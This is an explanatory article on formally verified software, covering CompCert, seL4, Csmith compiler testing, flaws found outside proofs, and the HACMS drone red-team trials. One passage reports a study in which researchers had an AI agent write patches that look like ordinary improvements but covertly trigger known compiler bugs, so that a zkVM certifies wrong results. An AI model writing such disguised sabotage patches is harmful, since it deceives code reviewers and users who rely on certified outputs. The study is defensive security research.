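| Line 1 | x | x = 4 | x = 4 |
| Line 2 | x | x = 4, a = 25 | x = 4 |
| Line 3 | b | x = 4, a = 25, b = 8 | x = 4, b = 8 |
| Line 4 | a | x = 4, a = 13, b = 8 | x = 4, a = 13, b = 8 |

The general argument has two cases for an instruction that calculates a variable r from other variables. If r is live afterwards, the optimizer keeps the instruction. The variables it reads are live just before it, so they have the same values in both programs, and both calculate the same r. If r is dead afterwards, the optimizer removes the instruction, so only the original program changes r, but the relation doesn't cover dead variables. In both cases, every other live variable is unchanged and so still has the same value in both programs.

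If x is 0, the original program divides by zero and goes wrong at line 1, while the optimized program continues and returns 5. The proof allows this difference because the simulation only has to match steps that the original program can take. *Desperately seeking software perfection* (Leroy, 2015) gives the removal of a division by zero as an example of improvement.

In Leroy's 2009 compiler, the register-allocation pass removed dead calculations of this kind. An algorithm found the live variables by working backwards through the program. The developers proved only that the algorithm's sets include every live variable. An extra variable in a set may prevent an optimization, but it can't make the compiled program wrong.

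The simulation runs in the opposite direction from seL4's, where every step of the code had to match a step of the more abstract description. In CompCert, every step of the source must match steps of the compiled code. This is enough to rule out other behavior in the compiled code because Leroy's 2009 proof uses deterministic languages. For given inputs, the compiled program has only one behavior, so it must be the one that matches the source. Leroy chose this direction because it is generally much easier to prove.

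### Checking the work of unproved code

Some parts of a compiler are hard to prove correct, but their output is easy to check. The best example in CompCert is the register allocator. A program may have hundreds of variables, while a processor has only a few dozen registers. Two variables can share a register if they are never live at the same time. Variables that don't fit in registers go on the stack, which is in slower memory.

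Compiler writers treat register allocation as a graph-coloring problem. Each variable is a node, a line joins any two variables that must not share a register, and the colors are registers and stack positions. Finding a good coloring is hard, and practical methods rely on intricate rules of thumb, but we can easily check a coloring by confirming that the two ends of each line have different colors.

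CompCert therefore left the coloring to ordinary, unproved code. A small checker, written and proved correct in Rocq, tested three conditions: that conflicting variables had different locations, that no variable was in a register where it would be overwritten, and that integers and floating-point numbers were in the right kind of register. If any condition failed, compilation stopped, so a bug in the coloring code could make CompCert reject a good program but could not make it accept a bad coloring.

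Researchers have divided this work between proved and unproved code in several ways. Leroy (2014), in *Compiler verification for fun and profit*, compares four of them:

| What the team proved | Lines of Rocq | Can it reject a valid program? |
|---|---|---|
| Checker for colorings, plus the code around it | 2,600 | Yes |
| The entire coloring algorithm | 12,000 | No |
| Checker for the output of any register allocator | 800 | Yes |
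| Coloring code that takes advice from an unproved helper | 2,800 | No |

The 800-line checker is the shortest and the most general. It works backwards through a function, keeping a list of which variable must be in which location. Suppose the source sets a to b + c, and the allocator's version adds registers R2 and R3 and puts the sum in R1. The code that follows needs a in R1 and d in R4. The checker removes the requirement on a, which this instruction meets, and adds the requirements that b be in R2 and c in R3 before the addition. The requirement on d stays. If the later code had needed d in R1, the checker would have rejected the translation, because the addition overwrites R1. At the start of the function, the locations required for its parameters must match where callers put them.

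CompCert has used a register allocator with this kind of check since version 2.0, released in 2013. Blazy points out that the check slows compilation because it has to run again for every program.

### Effort, speed and users

In 2009 the Rocq development had 42,000 lines and had taken about 3 person-years. By 2014 it had 100,000 lines and had taken 6 person-years. About 15% of those lines were the compiler itself, which Leroy considers equivalent to about 60,000 lines of Java. Another 8% defined the languages, and 71% were claims and their proofs.

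CompCert took less than a third of the 20.5 person-years spent on seL4's correctness proof. The comparison is rough because Leroy gives only round totals, but there are good reasons to expect a large gap. Each simulation relation in CompCert concerns a single pass, while seL4's invariants span the whole kernel. Leroy's team also wrote the verified parts of the compiler in Rocq's own programming language, which a tool converts to OCaml, an ordinary programming language, so the team needed no mathematical model of C to reason about its own code. A compiler can be written this way because, unlike a kernel, it can rely on the runtime system that OCaml needs.

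Programs compiled with CompCert run reasonably fast. In Leroy's 2009 tests on a PowerPC processor, they ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized output, but 7% slower than its output at -O1 and 12% slower than at -O2. Leroy had to assemble the small set of test programs himself, because the standard ones used features that CompCert did not support. In later measurements on the project's website, CompCert's output was slower than GCC 4's by about 10% at -O1, 15% at -O2 and 20% at -O3. The manual reports that it is about 10% slower than GCC 11's at -O1 on a 64-bit Arm processor. CompCert does worse on programs with a lot of matrix arithmetic, because it doesn't yet optimize loops.

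The speed of the compiled code is a large part of CompCert's appeal. Makers of safety-critical software commonly switch off their compiler's optimizations and review the assembly code by hand. Blazy said that users in avionics and nuclear power chose CompCert mainly to get faster code while still giving regulators the evidence they require. Blazy (2025) lists emergency power generators and flight-control navigation algorithms among CompCert's commercial uses.

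In early 2026, 18 years after its first public release, CompCert was qualified for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. The project describes the qualification on its news page as "a huge effort". Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) carries the announcement by AbsInt, which sells CompCert. According to AbsInt, makers of critical avionics software can now, for the first time, claim credit toward certification for their choice of compiler. Proofs about the source code can then replace some of the tests on the compiled code.

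AbsInt has sold and supported CompCert since a licensing agreement with Inria in 2014. A non-commercial version is on GitHub (Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues, 2023, *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*). Some source files also have an open-source license, the LGPL, but the compiler as a whole is not free software.

### The Csmith experiment

The best-known test of CompCert came from outside the project. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool the researchers built to generate random C programs.

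To test a compiler, Csmith has to produce programs with only one correct output. Random text is no use because the compiler rejects it, and most random valid C would contain undefined behavior, so no output would be wrong. The C standard of 1999 lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior and another 52 cases in which the compiler may choose among several results.

It builds each program piece by piece, choosing at random among the constructs that C's grammar allows. After each choice, it checks whether the new piece is safe and discards it if not. For example, it tracks what every pointer might refer to, so that the program never follows an invalid one. Where it can't establish safety in advance, it adds protection to the program, such as wrappers around arithmetic that might overflow. The finished program performs its calculations and then prints a checksum of its global variables.

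The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the checksums. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, it probably had a bug. This method would miss a mistake that every compiler made in the same way, but the team never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other leading open-source compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. One bug, in a version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux, made 1 compare as greater than 255. Two of the miscompilation bugs in GCC and 9 in LLVM appeared even with optimization switched off.

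The team found bugs in CompCert too. The first silent error involved the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and should give 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC produced code that gave 0, because it treated the comparison as unsigned. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which prepares the C program for the verified passes. Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to C's rules for converting between integer types.

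Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC. When a function needed a lot of stack space, the compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432. The processor allows only 16 bits for that number, so it can't go below −32,768. The description omitted this limit, so the proof covered a processor slightly more capable than the real one. The developers had assumed that the assembler would catch such numbers, and it did, so neither bug silently produced a bad program. The team also found a handful of crashes in CompCert itself, which the theorem does not rule out.

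The team found no wrong-code errors in the verified passes. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors in any part. The paper refers to CompCert's "apparent unbreakability".

CompCert is simpler than GCC, which surely accounts for some of the difference in bugs. CompCert's own unverified front end is a useful comparison, since it belonged to the same project and went through the same tests. It had six wrong-code bugs, and the verified passes had none, even though the team had designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in the middle stages of a compiler, where the optimizations are.

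However, Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation, so six CPU-years of testing provided no evidence about how CompCert compiles them.

Csmith was itself imperfect. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how Frama-C, a tool for analyzing C programs, found undefined behavior in some of the programs Csmith generated. Csmith in turn exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C.

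### Later tests

CompCert has changed a lot since 2011. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, returned to it after version 2.0 came out, partly because it had a new register allocator and could now inline functions, which means replacing a call with a copy of the function's code. Leroy had once told Regehr that inlining would be very difficult to handle in CompCert.

Regehr tested CompCert 2.0 on a million random programs with inlining off, and version 2.1 on another million with heavy inlining. CompCert miscompiled none of them. GCC, the reference compiler, run with optimizations off, miscompiled one program in the first run and none in the second. Clang, LLVM's C compiler, also miscompiled none in the second. So by then an ordinary compiler could do about as well on this test if it didn't optimize. Regehr expected GCC and Clang to each miscompile a few programs in a million with optimization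 on.

In a reply to the post, Leroy thanked Regehr for a different kind of bug that Csmith had found. Support for 64-bit integers had added new cases throughout the compiler, and the developers had missed several of them, which made CompCert stop with an internal error. The proof could not have caught these bugs because it covers only compilations that succeed.

Ordinary compilers still have many bugs. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 in GCC and LLVM from 72 hours of testing. But the ones it describes are crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks in the compilers themselves, so they are little evidence of how often today's compilers silently produce wrong code. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) points out that CompCert is not free of miscompilation outside its proved passes.

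### How much miscompilation matters

A bug that only random programs like Csmith's can trigger may never hurt anyone. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, measured how 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed would have affected real software. Random testing had found 27 of these bugs, users had reported 10, and a verification project called Alive had found the other 8. The team tested each bug by compiling 309 packages from the Debian operating system, over 10 million lines of code in all.

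For each bug, the team built one compiler with the fault and one without it. They recorded whether the faulty code ran during compilation, compared the resulting machine code, and ran the packages' own tests wherever it differed. Almost half of the 27 bugs from random testing changed the machine code of at least one package, but they usually affected very few functions. Across all the packages, the 27 bugs caused two test failures, and the other 18 bugs caused one. The team examined some of the remaining differences by hand and found that these either had no effect or had one only in very specific circumstances.

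For most software, then, a verified compiler would prevent very few failures, and bugs in the source code matter far more. CompCert's manual makes the same point about everyday programs. But the study counted failures in existing test suites and did not consider security, where an attacker may create the rare conditions that trigger a bug. Compiler bugs also matter more once someone has proved the source code correct, because the compiler is then one of the few remaining sources of bugs.

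## What flaws were found outside the proofs?

Researchers and developers have found gaps in the theorems, mistakes in the formal descriptions of programming languages and hardware, bugs in proof checkers, and defects in unproved code that runs alongside proved code.

### Theorems that covered too little

CompCert 2.4 miscompiled this program, which consists of two files:

```c
/* main.c */
#include <stdio.h>
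int x;
extern int *const p;
int main() {
    x = 1;
    *p = 0;
    printf("%d\n", x + x);
    return 0;
}

/* pointer.c */
extern int x;
int *const p = &x;
```

The constant p holds the address of x, so writing 0 through p sets x to 0. The program should then print 0, but it printed 2 when compiled with CompCert 2.4.

Programmers usually compile each file separately and then link the results. When CompCert compiles main.c, it cannot determine where p points, because that information is in pointer.c. A safe compiler would allow for p pointing to x. CompCert's analysis of read-only memory, which includes constants such as p, went wrong here. The compiler evidently treated x as 1 even after the write, and so computed x + x as 2.

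At that time, the theorem covered only programs compiled as a single unit, in which every definition is visible. The theorem was true, but most people don't build C programs that way. Researchers at Seoul National University found the bug while extending the proof to separate compilation, and reported it to Leroy. According to Monniaux and Boulmé, the theorem has covered separate compilation and linking since CompCert 2.7.

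Something similar seems to have happened with seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors. seL4 can host a complete guest operating system, managed by an ordinary program called a virtual machine monitor. After a certain sequence of switches between threads, the kernel could undo changes that the monitor had made to the guest's timer. The release notes for version 14.0.0 (seL4, 2025) credit Alison Felizzi with finding this defect and Ryan Barry with finding it independently during the integrity proofs. The previous version already included a configuration proved functionally correct for this type of processor, so the specification or the model of the hardware registers had probably allowed the behavior, and work on proving a different property exposed it.

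*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a gap of this kind that is still open. Developers learn what seL4's system calls do from a manual written in English, but nobody has proved that the abstract specification does what the manual describes. This matters to anyone who wants to verify a program that runs on seL4. For example, one team verified the main loop of the seL4 Microkit, a library for building systems on the kernel, but had to assume that the system calls it uses behave as expected.

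Calls that wait are the hardest to cover. A program that waits for a signal enters the kernel once, and its call finishes only when another program enters the kernel to send the signal. Any number of unrelated events may happen in between. The existing theorems describe what a call does within a single entry. In 2026, Sison's group had almost finished the proofs for some of these cases.

### Mistakes before and after the verified passes

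Unproved code does much of the work of preparing a C program for CompCert's verified passes, and prints their output as assembly text. Monniaux and Boulmé went through the bugs that people had found at both ends. This program exposes one from the front end:

```c
char a[] = {1, 2, 3};
int main() {
    char a[] = {1, 2, 3, 4}, b[sizeof(a)];
    return sizeof(b);
}
```

There are two arrays called a. Under C's rules, the inner one takes effect as soon as it is declared, even within the same line, so b should have 4 elements. CompCert used the outer array and gave b only 3. The verified passes then faithfully compiled the misread program. Monniaux and Boulmé found one other similar bug, in the initialization of structures with unnamed fields. They think real programs would rarely contain code that triggers either bug.

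Most of the bugs were at the other end of the compiler, in the code that expands and prints assembly instructions. The assembler rejects malformed instructions, so the dangerous bugs are those that print a valid but wrong one. For some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third, CompCert printed the arguments in the wrong order. CompCert-KVX, a version for a processor made by Kalray, printed "and" instead of "nand", which inverts every bit of the result. On four types of processor, the routine for copying blocks of memory tested incorrectly whether two of its registers were the same, and the faulty code compiled, assembled and linked without any warning.

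Some mistakes had not yet done any damage. CompCert's description of each processor lists the registers that an operation may overwrite, and for three types of processor these lists were incomplete. No program went wrong, because CompCert never kept anything important in the missing registers. But on two of those processors, some operations overwrote the register that holds a function's return address. A common optimization skips saving this address in functions that call no others. A developer could have added that optimization and proved it correct, and CompCert would still have produced broken programs.

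Monniaux and Boulmé blame the flaws on tedious, repetitive code and a lack of systematic tests, and recommend ordinary software engineering. They say academic researchers pay more attention to subtler risks, such as the translation from Rocq to OCaml, but Monniaux and Boulmé found no bug in that translation that had affected CompCert.

### What the hardware models left out

CompCert-KVX's model of the KVX processor also had an error. The processor has a load instruction that returns 0 when the address is invalid, instead of stopping the program, and the developers copied this rule from the processor's documentation. But in CompCert's model, an address just past the end of a block of memory is invalid, while the processor checks only whole pages and will usually return whatever is stored there. An optimization that relied on getting 0 could have passed the proof and failed on the real chip.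 The developers corrected the model so that the result of such a load could be anything.

One flaw outside seL4's proofs reached users. The release notes for version 13.0.0 (seL4, 2024) describe an error in how the kernel manages the processor's caches, which the proofs assume is correct. On some Arm processors, when the kernel cleared a piece of memory, the zeros might not reach main memory, so a program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. According to the notes, this "breaks functional correctness" in a sense, but an attack is unlikely because systems should not reuse memory across security boundaries anyway. The flaw dated back to version 4.0.0. The notes list two other flaws that affected only configurations without proofs, but they don't limit this one to those configurations.

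The best-known omission from the proofs is time. A processor keeps recently used data in its caches, and a program can tell whether its own data is still there by timing how long it takes to read. A spy program can fill a cache with its data, let another program run, and then time its reads. If some are now slow, the other program must have displaced that data, which reveals what part of memory the other program used.

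Spectre, an attack that researchers made public in 2018, uses cache timing to read secrets. Processors predict which way a program will branch and start executing instructions on that path early. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, but the data those instructions loaded stays in the caches. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes a program load from an address that depends on a secret, then time memory accesses to work out the address and, from it, the secret.

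Spectre leaks secrets through timing, which is outside the property that seL4's developers had proved. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, misleadingly asserts that Spectre violates this property, although the survey itself describes the property as one about storage channels, which carry information through the contents of memory. Slides by NICTA (2013) on the new proof had already warned that it "doesn't cover timing channels".

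The kernel cannot prevent timing leaks alone. It can divide the larger caches between programs, but it has to clear the smaller ones whenever it switches programs, and then wait so that every switch takes the same time. The x86 and Arm processors researchers tested had no instruction for clearing some of these components, so certain leaks were impossible to close. A recent RISC-V design has the necessary instructions, and researchers at UNSW Sydney are trying to prove that seL4 prevents timing leaks on hardware of this kind. According to Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026), their original plan to record every address the kernel touches left more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs. The work was still in progress in September 2026.

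### Unproved code alongside proved code

The release notes for seL4 versions 13.0.0 and 14.0.0 report three defects in configurations without proofs. They rate all three as critical, because each could crash the entire system:

| Defect | Configuration affected | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a null pointer when sending an interrupt to a virtual processor | Multicore Arm with virtualization | 12.0.0 and 12.1.0 |
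| Crash when a program asks to clear cached data for a page it can't write to | 64-bit Arm without virtualization | All from 5.0.0 until the fix in 13.0.0 |
| Wrong records of virtual processors | x86 with virtualization | 4.0.0 to 13.0.0 |

The null pointer is the kind of bug that the functional-correctness proof rules out. On x86, a program could trigger the crash by creating several virtual processors from the same block of free memory.

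A program needs particular capabilities to exploit any of the three defects. For the x86 defect, it must hold one capability for free memory and another for a table of capabilities. Systems with a fixed layout generally give their components neither, but in more flexible systems the components that allocate memory would commonly have both. The release notes for version 15.0.0 (seL4, 2026) have no section on security fixes.

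According to the notes, nobody had thoroughly tested the multicore Arm configuration. Poor testing may therefore explain some of the difference between configurations with proofs and those without, which weakens the evidence that proofs prevent defects.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) offers a better comparison because it searched for bugs in both proved and unproved code. It examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. Code review and testing revealed 16 bugs, many of them serious enough to crash servers or cause wrong results.

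All the bugs the study found were where verified components meet other components, according to its conclusion, which is quoted in a mailing-list message (Faria, 2017). They were in the specifications, the tools, and the shim layer, a thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified part to the operating system. The team searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols by which the computers coordinate, despite looking specifically for them.

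The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. For example, if a specification doesn't require the system to carry out each request at most once, a verified bank server could process the same withdrawal twice when the network delivers a message twice.

In 2026, a blogger ran a similar test on lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in the proof assistant Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blogger removed the theorems and documentation so they wouldn't discourage the search, then gave the code to a Claude agent. The agent spent about 19 hours running 16 fuzzers, programs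 that automatically test software on huge numbers of generated inputs. In more than 105 million runs, the fuzzers found four inputs that crashed the program, and the agent traced the crashes to two faults.

One flaw was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. An archive records the size of each file it contains, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking that the size was plausible. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

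The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program may write far more. Bentley's binary search had the same kind of mistake. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

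The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code, largely because Lean's design prevents most such errors even in programs without proofs. The agent's tools checked for crashes and memory errors, not wrong output, so the experiment hardly tested the theorem about compression. That theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker would send it other data.

### Bugs in the proof checker

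A faulty proof checker could accept a proof of something false, and Rocq has had about one critical bug a year on average. In one case, a user could prove a contradiction by defining a type with more than 255 constructors, which are the basic ways of building a value of that type. A contradiction implies every statement, so anyone exploiting the bug could have "proved" any program correct.

Monniaux and Boulmé nevertheless think it very unlikely that such a bug has affected CompCert. A developer would have to write a faulty optimization and then, while trying to prove it correct, accidentally trigger a bug in Rocq in a way that looked normal to anyone reading the proof. The optimization would also have to fail so rarely that testing missed it. The seL4 Foundation takes a similar view of Isabelle, and advises people who doubt the proof to worry instead about what it assumes about hardware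 and unproved code.

Users can also switch off some of Rocq's safety checks, such as the one that ensures every function eventually stops. Without that check, a user can prove a contradiction in only a few lines. A separate checking program lists any proofs that rely on the check being off, and CompCert has none.

This reasoning applies only to honest mistakes. Rocq's developers publish a list of its critical bugs and note how easily someone could trigger each one by accident. A person who wanted to pass off a false theorem could look through that list for a bug to exploit in an old version of Rocq.

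### Did any flaw contradict a theorem?

The researchers in Seoul found a second bug in CompCert 2.4, which didn't involve linking. Some processors have no instruction for converting a floating-point number to a 64-bit integer, so CompCert calls a helper function named `__i64_dtos`. The researchers wrote a program that defined its own `__i64_dtos`, which always returned 3. When the program converted 5.0 to an integer, it printed 3.

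The proof had relied on an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The axiom was that any helper functions the compiler finds in a program work correctly. The test program showed that this was false. The program was unusual because it used a name beginning with two underscores, which C reserves for the compiler and its libraries. Still, it was a single file, and CompCert compiled it incorrectly without reporting a problem. Read without its axioms, the theorem rules out such errors, but the developers had proved only that it holds if the axiom does.

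Experts don't agree on how to count such cases. Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that none of the problems they found were in CompCert's verified parts. *SoK* lists what appear to be the two bugs from version 2.4 as bugs in verified code, which CompCert's developers missed because of an incomplete specification and an invalid axiom. *SoK*'s description fits these two bugs better, because the faulty analysis was proved code and produced wrong results for ordinary users. Verified code could still have bugs, but only ones that involved something the theorem left out or assumed.

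In the other cases, the theorem still held for its mathematical model, and the flaws came from differences between the model and the real world. Nobody found a program that met all of a theorem's assumptions, including its axioms, and still violated its conclusion.

### An attacker who chooses where to look

A proof that covers most of a program should prevent most accidental failures, since these occur throughout the code, but an attacker can concentrate on the unproved parts. The published list of seL4's assumptions is as useful to an attacker as to a reviewer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported two potential issues in seL4, both in code that manages address translation, one of the parts that the proofs assume to be correct. Neither turned out to be an error.

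*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) measured how much difference a deliberate attacker makes by studying zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs). A zkVM runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the run was correct, so others can check the result without rerunning the program. Unlike the proofs about seL4 and CompCert, this proof covers a single run on particular inputs. SP1, one of the most popular zkVMs, secures more than $17 billion on blockchains.

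A zkVM's proof covers the machine code, not the source. If the compiler makes a mistake, the zkVM produces a valid proof of the wrong result. The team collected 88 known miscompilation bugs in LLVM and the Rust compiler, each with a small program that triggers it. On the zkVM SP1, 48 of the 88 led to a wrong output that SP1 would have certified.

The team then tested whether real programs trigger these bugs by accident. They compiled 13 programs from popular SP1 projects with both a faulty compiler and a corrected one, which gave 552 comparisons. In 447 of these, the two compilers produced identical machine code. In the other 105, the two versions gave the same results on every input the team tried. This agrees with what Marcozzi and colleagues found for Debian packages.

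Finally, the team gave an AI agent 20 projects and asked it to write small patches that looked like ordinary improvements but would trigger a known bug. It tried 366 combinations of a project and a bug and succeeded with 12, in 11 projects. In four cases, the program produced a wrong output, including an Ethereum client that rejected a valid block. In the other eight, the program failed on a valid input, so nobody could have produced a proof for it. The typical cost was about $40 per project.

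One of the patches was for a program that edits signed photographs and proves which edits it made. The patch added faster code for small brightness changes and left other cases, including −128, to the old code. An 8-bit number can be as low as −128 but no higher than 127, so negating −128 gives −128 again, and the patch used this to detect −128. A bug in LLVM made this check return false, so the new code handled −128 itself and darkened the photograph by 0. SP1 would have certified the unchanged photograph as darkened. The compiler supplied with version 4 of SP1 has this bug.

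The patched source code was correct for every input, so a reviewer would have found no error in it and a proof of its correctness would have succeeded.

Tan and colleagues used bugs that were already public and often put them back into newer compilers, so most of the experiment's 12 successes don't reflect weaknesses in software that people run now. Seven relied on the same LLVM bug. For ethical reasons, the team didn't submit any patches to the projects, so it is unclear how many the maintainers would have accepted. But a determined attacker could spend far more than $40 and might know of unreported bugs.

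A verified compiler would be the ideal defense, but none exists for Rust. Tan and colleagues suggest building every proposed change twice, once with the project's usual compiler and once with a version that has the latest fixes. Most fixes leave a program's machine code unchanged, so the two results will seldom differ, and reviewers should have time to investigate when they do.

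## Can a small verified part protect the unverified software around it?

Attackers can concentrate on unverified code, and most systems contain far too much of it to verify. In the microkerneldude blog post *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), Heiser ruled out a proof for Linux because verification effort grows with the square of code size. Linux had about 26 million lines at the time, roughly 2,600 times as many as seL4. Heiser puts seL4's original proof at 12 person-years, so by that rule a proof for Linux would take about 80 million person-years.

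The alternative is to leave most of the software unverified and limit the damage it can do. If a kernel provably keeps programs apart, an attacker who takes over one program gains only the authority that program already had.

### A drone with a hijacked camera

Hackers testing drones for DARPA, the US military's research agency, took over an ordinary quadcopter through a flaw in its video camera. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, they overwrote the encryption keys that protected its link to the ground, then flew it back to their own base.

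Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe a quadcopter designed to withstand such an attack. A flight computer controls the motors, and a separate mission computer runs the camera and talks to the ground station. The mission computer runs seL4, with the other software divided into components:

- The radio software exchanges encrypted messages with the ground station.
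- The crypto component holds the keys. It checks each command and forwards only the genuine ones.
- The CAN driver passes those commands to the flight computer over a network called a CAN bus.
- A virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, runs Linux with the camera and WiFi software.

Suppose an attacker breaks in through the camera and gains full control of Linux:

| What the attacker tries | Result |
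|---|---|
| Fake the camera's images or crash Linux | Works, because these belong to the virtual machine |
| Send messages to the crypto component | Works, because the virtual machine holds a capability for this |
| Overwrite the keys | Fails, because it holds no capability for that memory |
| Send a command straight to the CAN driver | Fails, because it holds no capability for that channel |

The attacker cannot overwrite the keys without access to the page of memory that contains them. The processor lets the virtual machine access only the pages that the kernel has mapped for it. A request to map another page must identify a capability for that page, and the virtual machine has none, so the kernel refuses the request.

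The attacker might still look for a sequence of system calls that makes the kernel hand over a capability or write to the page on the attacker's behalf. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* that authority confinement prevents the handover and integrity prevents the write. The integrity proof therefore rules out the step that gave the hackers control of the ordinary quadcopter.

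The flight computer's safety no longer depends on Linux, but it does depend on the crypto component never forwarding a forged command. It also depends on the camera and WiFi hardware if those devices can write directly to memory.

### The HACMS field test

DARPA tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which had three 18-month phases. The test aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself. The attackers, or Red Team, were professionals from two firms, Draper and AIS, according to Aviation Today's *darpa program makes progress with aircraft cyber security research* (2016).

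*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the Red Team had six weeks and full access to the source code and design documents, but could not tamper with the hardware. In the first round, against the original vehicles, the team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team compromised the helicopter within an hour and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

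The researchers then rebuilt much of the software. They wrote many of the new components in Ivory, a restricted programming language that prevents memory errors.

| | Quadcopter | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| **Mission computer** | seL4, with new communication and encryption software | seL4, with new authentication and part of the original 87,000 lines of C++ rewritten in Ivory |
| **Flight computer** | Control software rewritten in Ivory, on a verified operating system called eChronos | Outer control loops and input/output rewritten in Ivory |
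| **Left unverified** | Linux, with the camera and WiFi software | Linux, the camera software, other original code, and the flight computer's commercial operating system, VxWorks |

The helicopter's flight computer had to run VxWorks because of its hardware. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

Much of the new software had no proof of functional correctness either. Ivory prevents a program from corrupting memory but doesn't guarantee that the program does what it was meant to do. The helicopter's networking component was ordinary C, and most of the tool that assembled the final system was unverified.

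After the first phase, the Red Team spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt quadcopter by radio and failed. In the second phase, DARPA gave the team administrator access to Linux on the mission computer, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The team could run any code there but could not break out of the Linux partition or disrupt the flight of either vehicle. When it attacked the quadcopter from inside the partition during a flight, it destroyed the vision software, but everything needed for flying kept working.

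In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB device attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. Four years later, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter. Gernot Heiser (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list that they had failed.

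These results show that the new vehicles were much harder to attack, but not how much of the improvement came from proofs. The original quadcopter didn't encrypt its communications, and its first rebuilt version resisted radio attacks before it ran seL4. The test with administrator access is better evidence for isolation, though an unverified kernel that separated the same components might also have passed.

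The security proofs apparently did not cover the exact kernels used in flight. For Arm processors running virtual machines, Klein and colleagues list only functional correctness as proved. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor, and *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the proof for 64-bit x86 as unfinished. The Red Team's final report called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and recorded no failure of isolation in the verified components.

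### Would a microkernel have stopped Linux's worst bugs?

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, tried to separate the benefit of dividing up an operating system from the benefit of verifying its kernel. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public database rated as critical (at least 9 out of 10 for severity) by late 2017. For each, they asked what an attacker could have done if Linux's features had run as separate programs on seL4.

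The imagined victim was a bug-free application that needs a network connection, stored files and a display. Two of the authors classified each vulnerability independently, and the third settled disagreements. They assumed the worst, so if a description mentioned that an attacker might be able to run code, they took it that the attacker could. Three vulnerabilities had too little information to classify. The other 112 came out as follows:

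| Effect of the new design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by moving code out of the kernel | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the kernel is also verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but still a threat to the secrecy or integrity of data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

One bug in the first group was in a driver for wireless USB devices. A subtraction could give a negative result, which would make the driver copy a huge amount of data from the network into the kernel's memory. If the driver had run as a separate program, it could have overwritten only its own memory.

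On some Nexus phones, the kernel had a bug in how it handled pages of memory that programs may execute but not read. Moving code out of the kernel would not have helped, because every kernel has to manage memory pages, so a microkernel could have the same bug. A proof of functional correctness would rule it out.

In total, the new design would have eliminated 40% of the vulnerabilities and made 96% less than critical. These are best-case figures, because nobody has built the operating system and the study doesn't count any new vulnerabilities it might introduce. The application also has to protect itself where it can, for example by encrypting its files so that a compromised file system cannot read them. Few existing applications do this, because on Linux they have to trust the whole kernel anyway.

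The classification also depends on judgment. One file-system bug appears in the paper's discussion as only a loss of service, but in its full table as a threat to data.

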